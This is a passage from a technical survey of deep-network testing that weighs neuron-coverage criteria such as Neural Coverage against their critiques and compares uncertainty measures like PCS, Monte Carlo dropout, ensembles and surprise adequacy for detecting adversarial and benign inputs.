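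Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score (−0.16 to −0.29) and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Strong activation coverage was the only coverage criterion that correlated positively with robustness, and it did so weakly and only on CIFAR-10.

This large study used more than 6,100 hours of computing on graphics processors. It kept the test images the same and varied the networks, and found that networks in which the same images activate more neurons are not more robust. However, a tester normally has one network and wants to know which of two test sets will reveal more of its failures, and a correlation across networks has little bearing on that.

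In a second analysis, closer to practice, Dong and colleagues tested whether retraining improved robustness more when the added adversarial examples had raised coverage more. They found no such relationship for any criterion, and a negative one for top-*k* coverage on CIFAR-10. As one possible explanation, they suggest that a retrained network is almost a new network, so a gain in coverage measured with the old tests may not carry over. They also found that some correlations between their measures changed direction in one family of networks, GoogLeNet, so an average over all the networks may hide differences.

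Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of deliberately raising neuron coverage. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, this can be counterproductive because the resulting inputs may be less natural and higher coverage may even be associated with poorer fault detection.

### 210 comparisons on ordinary images

Aghababaeyan and colleagues kept the network fixed, varied the test set, and used ordinary images instead of adversarial ones. For each of six combinations of network and dataset, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They grouped similar misclassified images and treated each group as a fault. They then counted the faults in each test set and correlated this count with seven coverage criteria, two of which measure how far a test image's neuron outputs are from those of the training data.

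That makes 6 × 5 × 7 = 210 correlations, of which 18 were positive and statistically significant. *K*-multisection coverage had the most, with 5 out of 30. Neuron coverage had 2 out of 30, and one of the distance-based criteria had none. If coverage and faults were unrelated, chance would produce about five positive results at the usual 5% level, so 18 might reflect a faint real relationship, but this is hard to judge because the 210 results share test sets and are not independent. No criterion correlated with faults consistently enough for a tester to rely on it.

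Comparing sets of equal size was important. Adding an image to a set can never lower neuron coverage or the number of failures found, so large sets would score higher than small ones on both even if coverage were useless. But random sets of the same size probably differ little in coverage, so the experiment is weaker evidence about sets built specifically to raise it. Also, with only 60 sets per comparison, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to count as significant.

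Geometric diversity, a measure of how varied the images are, did much better than coverage, with significant positive correlations in all 30 cases. It is computed without access to the network under test, from lists of numbers that describe the images' content, and it grows with the volume those lists span. The correlations were modest, mostly around 0.3, and two details make the result less impressive. VGG-16 produced the lists and also described the misclassified images for grouping, so the diversity score and the groups both depend on the same network. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the share of misclassified images, so diversity's advantage depends on accepting that the groups represent faults.

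The studies disagree on whether coverage at least reflects the diversity of the inputs. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no correlation between the two for images. For language models, Ren and colleagues found that coverage rose as expected with the variety of the inputs in 26 of 33 cases, and with the number of categories represented in 30 of 33.

### Neural Coverage

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021, presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2023), Yuan, Pang and Wang accepted much of this criticism but blamed the particular criteria. A neuron below the threshold can still affect the network's answer, unlike a program statement that doesn't run. Neurons in a layer also work together, but the earlier criteria mostly treat them one at a time. Yuan and colleagues drew up eight requirements for a better criterion, including that it should use the neurons'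 continuous outputs, account for correlations between neurons, and have no settings for the user to choose.

Their proposal, Neural Coverage (NLC), starts from the covariance of each pair of neurons in a layer:

$$\varsigma_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[(o_i - \mathbb{E}[o_i])(o_j - \mathbb{E}[o_j])\big]$$

Here $o_i$ is the output of neuron $i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the tests. The covariance is positive if two neurons tend to rise and fall together, and the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons, the score is the average size of all these values:

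$$NLC_l = \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\varsigma_{ij}|$$

The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores. Tests that spread the neurons' outputs more widely usually score higher. Yuan and colleagues report that NLC correlates substantially with a test set's diversity and its ability to reveal errors, and that a search guided by NLC finds more errors, and more varied ones.

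Kim and colleagues published a critique at the same conference in 2026. Their central objection needs only one neuron, for which NLC is simply the variance. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. If the tester adds two more tests, with outputs of +5 and −5, the variance becomes

$$\frac{100 + 100 + 25 + 25}{4} = 62.5$$

The tester has added tests and the score has dropped. Yuan and colleagues had noticed this problem and updated the score only when a new test raised it, but then the same four tests can score differently depending on their order. Starting with +10 and −10 gives 100, and the later tests have no effect. Starting with +5 and −5 gives 25, which the other two tests raise to 62.5.

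On real networks the effect is smaller but noticeable. When Kim and colleagues shuffled each test set 20 times, the lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, depending on the network, and up to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case, so the sum over layers mostly measures that layer. NLC also has no maximum, so testers have no score at which to stop.

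The formula also discards some of the information about correlations that motivated it. Kim and colleagues give two covariance tables for three neurons. In one, the first neuron correlates with the second and the second with the third. In the other, only the first and third correlate. The absolute values sum to 16 in both, so NLC is the same. They suggest using the determinant instead, which is 56 for the first table and 48 for the second, but concede that this would not fix the other problems.

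NLC is hard to defend as a measure of how much testing someone has done. It may still be useful for guiding a search, where the tester just wants inputs unlike the earlier ones, and Kim and colleagues consider that part of the original study well designed.

### Coverage and the power to reveal failures

Yuan and colleagues judged coverage criteria partly by whether sets of adversarial examples scored higher than the ordinary test set. Kim and colleagues reject this standard because coverage differs from the ability to reveal failures. In ordinary software, one test that triggers a fault usually covers less of the program than a large set of passing tests. Likewise, every example in an adversarial set could cause a failure, and the set could still have low coverage.

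This argument undermines the early evidence in favour of coverage, which came from higher scores for adversarial examples. It also means that a criterion isn't necessarily bad if it fails to single them out. But it doesn't make coverage evidence of reliability. Kim and colleagues themselves say that the main purpose of a criterion is to ensure that tests detect most of the faults that would otherwise emerge in use, so a criterion must have some connection with faults. Even a strong connection would not give a tester the probability of failure per demand, because neuron coverage gives a neuron that responds to one input in a million the same weight as one that responds to every input.

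Most studies of the connection between neuron coverage and fault detection have used adversarial examples as the faults. Such a study can show whether coverage changes on attacked inputs and, with a noise control, whether that change is related to failure. It can't show whether tests with higher coverage would expose wrong labels in the training data, a badly chosen learning rate or ordinary mistakes, and the lack of a correlation doesn't rule that out. Aghababaeyan and colleagues did include ordinary mistakes in their experiments and found mostly negative results, though only for fairly small image classifiers.

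A more direct method is to introduce faults and see which tests detect them. Kim and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with 101 mutants, which are versions of a network with an artificial fault of the kind a developer might make. The original test set detected 44 of them. A second set, containing images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's predictions, detected 46, although Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such a set must be weaker. A difference of two mutants hardly proves that the second set is better, but it counts against the assumption. Kim and colleagues recommend evaluating coverage criteria on faults like these or, preferably, on real faults made by developers, for which no comprehensive benchmark exists yet.

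## How a network's uncertainty is measured

Uncertainty measures give each input its own score, so a tester with 10,000 unlabelled pictures and time to check 500 can use them to choose which ones to check. Neuron coverage is poorly suited to this because it describes a whole set of tests. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) also point out in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* that it is unclear when an input that activates more neurons is a better test. The simplest uncertainty measures need only the softmax output of a single run. Others run altered copies of the network or compare the input with the training data. These measures can rank the same pictures quite differently.

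### Scores from a single run

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a picture the softmax output (0.51, 0.47, 0.02). Four common measures use nothing but these scores $P_i$:

- One minus the top score: $1 - 0.51 = 0.49$.
- Prediction confidence score (PCS), the top score minus the second: $0.51 - 0.47 = 0.04$. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for the distance to the boundary between the top two classes. A low PCS means high uncertainty, so its scale runs the opposite way to the other three.
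- Entropy: $-\sum_i P_i \ln P_i = 0.343 + 0.355 + 0.078 \approx 0.78$ nats. (A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is the natural one.)
- Gini impurity: $1 - \sum_i P_i^2 = 1 - 0.481 \approx 0.52$. This is the chance that two labels drawn at random according to the scores would differ.

All four measures rank inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are three or more. For a second picture with the output (0.51, 0.25, 0.24), one minus the top score is again 0.49, but PCS is 0.26, entropy is 1.03 nats and Gini impurity is 0.62. The first picture is more uncertain by PCS because its top two scores are nearly tied, while the second is more uncertain by entropy and Gini impurity because its scores are more spread out.

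The maximum entropy also grows with the number of classes, from $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ for MNIST's ten to $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ for ImageNet's thousand. A cut-off chosen on MNIST is therefore of little use on ImageNet.

### Calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network perfectly calibrated if a top score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the answer is right, and likewise at every other level:

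$$\Pr(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{top score} = p) = p$$

To check a real network, researchers sort its answers on $n$ labelled inputs into $M$ bins by top score. They then compare the accuracy in each bin, $\text{acc}_m$, with the average top score there, $\text{conf}_m$. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers $n_m$ in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n} \, |\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m|$$

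Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers have an average top score of 0.95 and an accuracy of 90%, and the other 400 have an average of 0.70 and an accuracy of 60%. The error is then $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.07$.

On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues found that a five-layer LeNet was well calibrated. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average top score was far above its accuracy. They suggest that even after a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing the scores closer to 1. The study is from 2017, and its result may not hold for later designs.

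One correction, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax. Logits of 2, 1 and 0.1, which gave scores of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 earlier, give 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19 with $T = 2$. Developers choose $T$ on held-out data. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out. The same paper cites a large comparison from 2019 in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the test data differed from the training data. A value of $T$ that works on held-out data may therefore leave the network poorly calibrated in use.

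Good calibration does not make a measure good at finding failures. A network that gives every answer a top score of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help choose which pictures to check. Another network might give all its correct answers 0.99 and all its wrong ones 0.98. It would be badly calibrated, yet its scores would separate failures from correct answers perfectly. AUC-ROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so it doesn't measure whether answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

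### High scores far from the training data

A network can also be very confident about inputs unlike anything in its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for ReLU networks. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply all its values by a number $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ grows, the top softmax score approaches 1:

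$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \max_k P_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

This happens because, once $\alpha$ is large enough, increasing it further no longer switches any unit on or off. The logits then change linearly with $\alpha$, usually at different rates. Suppose a network with two classes has logits of $0.3\alpha$ and $0.1\alpha$. The top score is 0.55 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.88 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 50$, although the network has learned nothing about inputs that far out. Temperature scaling only delays the effect. With $T = 10$, the top score reaches the same values when $\alpha$ is ten times as large.

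The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region, a condition Hein and colleagues expect practically every trained network to meet. A more serious limitation is that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and cannot be scaled up forever. It does show that a high softmax score is not in itself evidence that an input resembles the training data. Some other classifiers are less overconfident far from the training data. For example, radial basis function networks, which compute each logit from the input's distances to the training examples, give all classes nearly equal scores there.

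### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step to prevent the network from fitting its training examples too closely. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on and running the same input through the network $T$ times, with different units switched off each time. (From here on, $T$ no longer means temperature.) If the answers vary a lot, the network is uncertain.

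Their justification is Bayesian. Training produces one set of weights $\omega$, but other sets would fit the training data $D$ about as well. A Bayesian gives every possible set a probability in the light of the data, written $p(\omega \mid D)$ and known as the posterior, and averages the predictions of them all:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega \approx \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, \omega_t)$$

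The integral cannot be computed exactly for a network of useful size. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout before every layer of weights amounts to fitting a simpler distribution to the posterior of a related statistical model, a deep Gaussian process. Drawing a set of weights from this simpler distribution means setting random columns of the weight matrices to zero, which is what dropout does when it switches off a unit. Each dropout run is therefore one draw $\omega_t$, and the average over the runs approximates the integral.

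One test of dropout as an uncertainty measure used a LeNet trained on MNIST and 12 images of a digit 1 at increasing angles of rotation. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the two images classified as 5, the softmax scores from 100 dropout runs were spread over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so a single run could have produced a high score by chance.

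Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, question the Bayesian reading of dropout. They argue that a sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data, whereas developers often set the dropout rate without reference to the data. They find it more plausible to regard dropout as an average over many networks that share weights. According to *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, a lower dropout rate gives lower uncertainty in a network of fixed size. In one of Gal and Ghahramani's experiments, though, networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had almost the same uncertainty after full training. It is safest to compare dropout scores only between inputs to the same network at the same rate. The Bayesian theory also assumes that the network was trained with dropout, so it does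 not cover a network trained without dropout in which a tester later switches it on.

### Counting the votes

The simplest way to summarise $T$ dropout runs is to count their answers. Let $L_k(x)$ be the answer of run $k$ and $l_{max}$ the most common answer. The variation ratio (VR) is the share of runs that give any other answer:

$$VR(x) = 1 - \frac{|\{k : L_k(x) = l_{max}\}|}{T}$$

The variation ratio for the original prediction (VRO) replaces the most common answer with the answer of the unaltered network, $L_M(x)$:

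$$VRO(x) = 1 - \frac{|\{k : L_k(x) = L_M(x)\}|}{T}$$

Suppose the network's answer is A and five dropout runs give A, B, B, B and B. One run differs from the most common answer, B, so VR is 0.2. Four differ from the network's answer, A, so VRO is 0.8. Zhang and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the network is wrong and every dropout run is right. VR is then 0 and VRO is 1. VRO is never lower than VR, because no answer can occur in more runs than the most common one.

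Vote counts ignore the margin within each run. If every run outputs (0.51, 0.49), both ratios are 0, although each run is close to a tie. They are also coarse. Fifty runs allow only 51 different values of VRO, so in a ranking of 10,000 pictures many will tie. Chance adds an error as well. If half of all possible dropout runs would disagree with the network, the standard error of VRO is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{T}}$$

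or about 0.16 with 10 runs, 0.07 with 50 and 0.05 with 100.

### Noise in the data and ignorance of the model

Two further measures use the full softmax outputs of the runs. Let $P_i^k$ be the score of class $i$ in run $k$, and $\bar{P}_i$ its average over the runs. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averages:

$$PE(x) = -\sum_i \bar{P}_i \ln \bar{P}_i$$

Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual runs:

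$$MI(x) = PE(x) - \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \Big( -\sum_i P_i^k \ln P_i^k \Big)$$

Two pictures can have the same predictive entropy and very different mutual information:

| Outputs of the runs | Average output | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of a run | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

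In the upper row, all the runs agree that the picture is equally likely to belong to either class. In the lower row, each run is certain, but half of them must be wrong.

*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. For example, the best possible prediction for a fair coin is 50% heads, however many tosses the network has seen. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the training data leave the network's weights poorly determined. Mutual information measures the epistemic part, because it is how much we would expect to learn about the weights from the correct label. Predictive entropy includes both parts, so a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7 has high predictive entropy but low mutual information.

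Training on more pictures of the same type should help repair a network that is uncertain because its training data included too few of them. It won't help if the picture itself is ambiguous, and the person who labels it may have to guess too.

Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, since the amount subtracted is never negative. Smith and Gal point out that an attack that raises the score of one class tends to lower predictive entropy, and therefore the ceiling on mutual information. The theorem about distant inputs creates a similar difficulty. A ReLU network with some units switched off is still a ReLU network, so nearly every dropout run will be close to certain on inputs far from the training data. Mutual information is high if the runs are certain of different classes, but if they all settle on the same class, it is near 0, as are all the other measures computed from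 the runs.

Some researchers use a cruder measure, the variance of the softmax scores across the runs, averaged over the classes. Smith and Gal showed that this measure is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information. In the lower row of the table, the leading term is 0.5 and the exact mutual information is 0.69.

### Deep ensembles

Another way to measure uncertainty is to train several networks instead of randomly altering one. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues start each network from different random weights, show it the whole training set in a different random order, and average the softmax outputs. They recommend five networks by default. Giving each network its own random sample of the training data made the results worse, perhaps because such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

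The formulas for predictive entropy and mutual information stay the same, with networks in place of dropout runs. A tester can also compute VRO by comparing the product under test with the other networks. This closely resembles differential testing and has the same weakness, since the networks may all make the same mistake. An outside tester also often lacks the training data and computing power needed to train more networks.

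### Surprise adequacy

Surprise adequacy, proposed by Kim, Feldt and Yoo, measures how unusual an input is compared with the training data. It uses the activation trace $a(x)$, the list of outputs that neurons, usually those in a single layer, produce for input $x$. The tester first records the trace of every training input.

The likelihood form estimates how densely the training traces lie around the new one. It places a small bell-shaped curve $K$ on each of the $N$ training traces and averages their heights at the new trace. Surprise is the negative logarithm of this density:

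$$LSA(x) = -\ln \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} K\big(a(x) - a(x_i)\big) \right)$$

For classifiers, Kim, Feldt and Yoo include only the training inputs that the network puts in the same class as $x$, because a picture may look ordinary among all the training pictures but very unusual for a cat.

The distance form needs two steps. If the network classifies the new picture as a cat, find the nearest training trace that it also classifies as a cat, and call the distance to it $d_a$. From that training cat, find the nearest trace of any other class, at distance $d_b$. Then

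$$DSA(x) = \frac{d_a}{d_b}$$

If the nearest training cat is 3 units from the new picture and the nearest dog is 4 units from that cat, the surprise is 0.75. If the picture were 1 unit from the same cat, the surprise would be 0.25. Kim, Feldt and Yoo intend the ratio to show how close an input is to a class boundary, but it does so only roughly, because $d_b$ is measured from the training cat rather than the new picture. Two pictures equally far from that cat therefore score the same, even if one lies towards the dogs and the other away from them.

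Both forms can take a lot of time and memory because they compare each new input with many training traces. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, calculate that the distance form could need more than 98 gigabytes of memory on MNIST, with 1,600 neurons, 60,000 training images, eight parallel threads and batches of 32 inputs. A faster variant replaces the individual traces with their average and covariances and computes the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average, adjusted for how much the neurons normally vary together. The time per input then does not depend on the size of the training set.

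### Ambiguity and atypicality

*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods by the type of mistake they are suited to finding. An input is ambiguous if two classes compete for it, and atypical if it is unlike the training examples of the class the network chose. PCS addresses ambiguity, and the likelihood form of surprise adequacy addresses atypicality. Each can miss the other type of mistake, because an atypical picture far from every boundary can have a high PCS, and an ambiguous picture midway between two well-populated classes can have an ordinary activation trace.

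The division between ambiguity and atypicality resembles, but does not match, the one between noise and ignorance. Ambiguity and atypicality describe where an input lies in relation to the training data, while epistemic uncertainty describes how much the plausible sets of weights disagree about that input, and these may all agree on an atypical input. Li and colleagues also classify one minus the top score as a measure of atypicality, which is hard to reconcile with the theorem that the top score can approach 1 far from all training data.

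Their own score combines both aspects. It uses the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, a list $z$ of $d$ numbers scaled to length 1. For each class $c$, let $r_c$ be the distance from $z$ to its $k$-th nearest training example in that class, where $k$ is proportional to the size of the class. A short distance means a dense neighbourhood, so the estimated density is

$$\hat{f}(z \mid c) \propto \frac{1}{r_c^{\,d}}$$

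Let $\hat{c}$ be the class that the network chose and $c^*$ its strongest competitor. If all classes are equally common in the training data, the two parts of the score are

$$s_{amb} = \frac{\hat{f}(z \mid c^*)}{\hat{f}(z \mid \hat{c})} = \left(\frac{r_{\hat{c}}}{r_{c^*}}\right)^d \qquad s_{atyp} = \frac{1}{\hat{f}(z \mid \hat{c})} \propto r_{\hat{c}}^{\,d}$$

Otherwise, the ambiguity part also accounts for how common each class is. Suppose $d$ is 2 and the network classifies two pictures as cats. The first has distances of 0.2 to the cats and 0.4 to the dogs, and the second has distances of 0.6 and 1.2. Both have an ambiguity of $0.5^2 = 0.25$, but the second is $3^2 = 9$ times as atypical.

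Li and colleagues take the logarithm of each part and rescale it so that it runs from 0 to 1 over the whole test set. They then combine the two parts with a weight $\lambda$:

$$s = (1 - \lambda)\, \tilde{s}_{amb} + \lambda\, \tilde{s}_{atyp}$$

If both pictures have a rescaled ambiguity of 0.5, and their rescaled atypicality scores are 0.2 and 0.8, the usual atypicality weight of 0.2 gives combined scores of 0.44 and 0.56. The same selection procedure gave a weight of 0.01 for ImageNet-100, which has more classes and fewer examples of each.

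Because of the rescaling, one extremely atypical picture in the test set pushes the atypicality of all the others towards 0, so their order depends mostly on ambiguity. A picture's score therefore depends on the rest of the test set, and a system in use would need a fixed reference set to score a single new input.

### What each measure costs

The following table compares the work needed to score the 10,000 MNIST test images with a network already trained on the other 60,000.

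| Measure | Runs of a network | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the top score, PCS, entropy, Gini impurity | 10,000 | Almost none |
| VR, predictive entropy or mutual information, 50 dropout runs | 500,000 | Almost none |
| VRO, 50 dropout runs | 510,000 | Almost none |
| Ensemble of five | 50,000 | Training four more networks |
| Surprise adequacy, or Li and colleagues' score | 70,000 | Comparing each image with stored training data |

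The choice of 50 dropout runs follows Zhang and colleagues, who used 100 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Gal and Ghahramani obtained reasonable estimates on one task with only 10. The runs are independent, so suitable hardware can do them in parallel. If dropout affects only the last layer, as in the rotated-digit experiment, the computer can calculate the earlier layers once and reuse the result.

For distance-based measures, the number of network runs is a poor guide to total computing time. Li and colleagues timed several methods on 26,032 pictures of house numbers. A version of distance-based surprise adequacy took 9 hours 52 minutes, a version using the Mahalanobis distance took about 26 minutes, their own score took 35 seconds, and PCS took 0.06 seconds. The PCS time probably excludes running the network, since they report a similar time for 70,000 texts, which is far too short for the language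 model BERT to process them.

In testing before release, labelling usually takes longer than computing the uncertainty measures. A computer can run a network as small as LeNet-5 half a million times in far less time than a person needs to label the 10,000 pictures. Computing time matters more when the measure has to work while the network is in use. A car that must respond within a fraction of a second may have time for one run of a large network but not for 100.

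## Experiments on telling adversarial from benign inputs

An uncertainty measure can help a tester find failures only if failures tend to score as more uncertain than correct answers. Researchers have mostly tested this with adversarial examples, because an attack produces thousands of failures with known correct labels. In some experiments the measures separate adversarial from benign inputs almost perfectly, while in others they rate nearly every adversarial input as less uncertain than the benign ones. Much of this difference comes from how long the attack ran.

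### Early results with dropout

Real pictures occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible images. The early work started from the guess that an attack might push a picture out of that part, into a region where the training data did little to determine the network's answers. If so, the answers should differ between dropout runs.

Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, compared an ordinary network with dropout networks of the same design on MNIST, using ten dropout runs per image. They attacked all the networks with FGSM at increasing step sizes. At a step of 0.2, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary network confidently misclassified a 7 that still looked much like a 7. The dropout networks also gave wrong answers, but their predictive entropy was high and kept rising as the step grew.

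Li and Gal also pushed images of other digits towards the class 0 in many small steps. By the time a dropout network was confident that an image was a 0, it looked like a 0, so the network's answer was arguably correct. They call these "initial results", which seems fair because they used one easy dataset and did not measure a detection rate.

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) tested a detector that used the variance of the softmax scores over 50 dropout runs and an estimate of how densely the training images of the predicted class lie around the new image in the network's last hidden layer. A logistic regression combined these two numbers into one score, with a learned weight for each. They also included a control that early studies of neuron coverage lacked: a noisy copy of each image, with about as much random change as the attack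 had caused, which the detector had to treat as harmless.

The combined score had an AUC-ROC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on pictures of house numbers, with all attacks pooled. However, Feinman and colleagues trained the logistic regression on examples from the same attacks, so these figures are weaker evidence of how well the score would detect an unfamiliar attack.

### Mutual information and the holes in dropout

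Smith and Gal's main argument for mutual information is that predictive entropy raises false alarms on ambiguous images. They illustrated this by combining pairs of different MNIST digits in two ways. The first averages the pixels, which gives something like a double exposure that resembles no real digit. The second uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. Averaging the compressed versions of two digits and reconstructing an image from the result gives a plausible shape halfway between them. Entropy was high for both kinds of image, but mutual information was high only for the double exposures.

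Smith and Gal also found gaps in dropout's uncertainty estimates. They compressed each image of a digit to two numbers so that they could map the network's uncertainty and turn any point on the map back into a picture. The map had "holes", regions where the pictures were nonsense but the dropout network was confident. For example, it classified one meaningless scrawl as a 2. They attribute the holes to dropout exploring only sets of weights close to a single solution, so that its runs share many mistakes. Combining several dropout networks, each trained from different starting weights, filled some of the holes.

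The last experiment used photographs of cats and dogs, and a ResNet with dropout only before its final layer. Against BIM, mutual information had an AUC-ROC of 72.8% and predictive entropy had 7.1%, so the network was usually more certain about attacked photographs than about harmless ones. A detector that flagged unusually confident answers would have scored 92.9%, but the experimenter would have needed to know in advance whether the attack would raise or lower entropy. Against the single-step attack, mutual information scored 55.7% and entropy 42.6%, both close to guessing.

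### Five measures on four networks

Zhang and colleagues compared PCS and four dropout measures on a larger scale, using 9,000 benign images per network and adversarial versions of those images generated with BIM, C&W, DeepFool and FGSM. The table shows the lowest and highest AUC-ROC across the four attacks, in percent.

| Network | PCS | VRO | VR | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
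| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 99.44–100.00 | 98.31–99.08 | 90.23–95.52 | 82.86–90.09 | 81.52–87.36 |
| NIN (CIFAR-10) | 99.43–99.95 | 98.80–99.46 | 87.93–93.97 | 85.99–91.69 | 86.48–91.54 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 99.23–99.97 | 97.28–98.28 | 85.87–90.74 | 83.93–88.25 | 84.59–88.24 |
| MobileNet (ImageNet) | 79.36–99.95 | 77.47–87.93 | 77.13–86.49 | 67.80–74.03 | 67.35–72.32 |

PCS, which needs a single run of the network, beat every dropout measure in all 16 combinations of network and attack. VRO came second each time. Mutual information did about as well as predictive entropy, although it had done far better on the cats and dogs. All the measures did worse on MobileNet, where PCS had its lowest result, 79.36%, against DeepFool.

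VRO distinguished adversarial from benign inputs better than VR did. On ResNet-20, C&W examples had a mean VRO of 0.869, so on average 87% of the dropout runs disagreed with the network's wrong answer. If the runs chose at random between two tied classes, only about half would disagree. Most runs probably returned to the correct class, which suggests that the attack's changes work against one exact set of weights and often fail when dropout turns some units off. VR does not capture this shift because those runs agree with each other.

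The comparison leaves out test images that NIN misclassifies without any attack, so an AUC-ROC of 99% is little help to a tester who wants to find them.

### Failures from testing tools

Zhang and colleagues also collected adversarial examples from two testing tools, DeepHunter and TensorFuzz. Both repeatedly alter images at random and use a form of coverage to decide which altered images to keep working on. The researchers ran DeepHunter once with neuron coverage and once with *k*-multisection coverage. From 500 benign images per dataset, each run produced between 1,436 and 20,541 adversarial examples. These are the average scores for ResNet-20:

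| Inputs | Mean PCS | Mean VRO |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.945 | 0.072 |
| BIM | 0.005 | 0.865 |
| C&W | 0.016 | 0.869 |
| DeepFool | 0.023 | 0.850 |
| FGSM | 0.096 | 0.828 |
| TensorFuzz | 0.392 | 0.457 |
| DeepHunter, *k*-multisection coverage | 0.548 | 0.398 |
| DeepHunter, neuron coverage | 0.574 | 0.388 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that benign inputs usually combine a high PCS with a low VRO, and adversarial inputs a low PCS with a high VRO. They then generated inputs that break this pattern. Their conclusion fits the four attacks well, but they also apply it to the testing tools, where it fits poorly. They define a low PCS as below 0.3 and a high VRO as above 0.6, and none of the tools' averages on ResNet-20 meets either cut-off.

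They attribute the difference to how the tools search. An attack gradually lowers the score of the correct class, whereas a single random alteration can reduce it from 0.99 to 0.10 and leave another class far ahead.

They report no AUC-ROC for the tools' inputs, but their means and variances allow a rough estimate. If the scores in both groups followed bell-shaped curves, with means $\mu_b$ and $\mu_a$ for benign and adversarial inputs and variances $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_a^2$, then

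$$\text{AUC-ROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_b - \mu_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_a^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For PCS against DeepFool on MobileNet, the formula gives

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.788 - 0.415}{\sqrt{0.082 + 0.135}}\right) \approx \Phi(0.80) \approx 79\%$$

which agrees with the measured 79.36%. Real scores are not bell-shaped, so the agreement may be partly luck. For the tools' inputs, the formula gives about 84% to 95% on ResNet-20 and only 61% to 65% on MobileNet. PCS would then be only modestly better than guessing at finding the MobileNet failures that random alteration produces.

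### The point at which an attack stops

Zhang and colleagues say their attacks stop once the label changes, which leaves the top two classes almost tied and PCS close to 0. An AUC-ROC above 99% is then almost guaranteed if few benign inputs are also near a tie.

FGSM's examples had a low mean PCS, from 0.012 to 0.096 on the four networks, even though FGSM takes only one step. Presumably the software tried many step sizes and kept the smallest one that worked. DeepFool's examples on MobileNet had a much higher mean PCS of 0.415, perhaps because its last step carried many images well past the boundary. PCS did worst on this combination of attack and network.

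Feinman and colleagues had already tested the effect of the stopping point. They ran one version of BIM that stops when the label changes and another that continues for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. They used the same networks, test images and dropout measure for both. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised the dropout variance of 83.4% of the images when it stopped early, but of only 4.0% when it continued. On MNIST, the share fell from 99.2% to 60.7%.

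The longer attack lowered the estimated density of training images around 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 76.4% for the attack that stopped early. The images were less ambiguous but more atypical, meaning that the network was confident about them even though they did not resemble the training images of the class it chose. The combined detector therefore did better against the longer attack on CIFAR-10 (95.4%, up from 81.1%) and on house numbers (99.9%, up from 82.1%). It did worse on MNIST, falling from 97.2% to 82.1%, so the density estimate doesn't always make up for the lost dropout signal.

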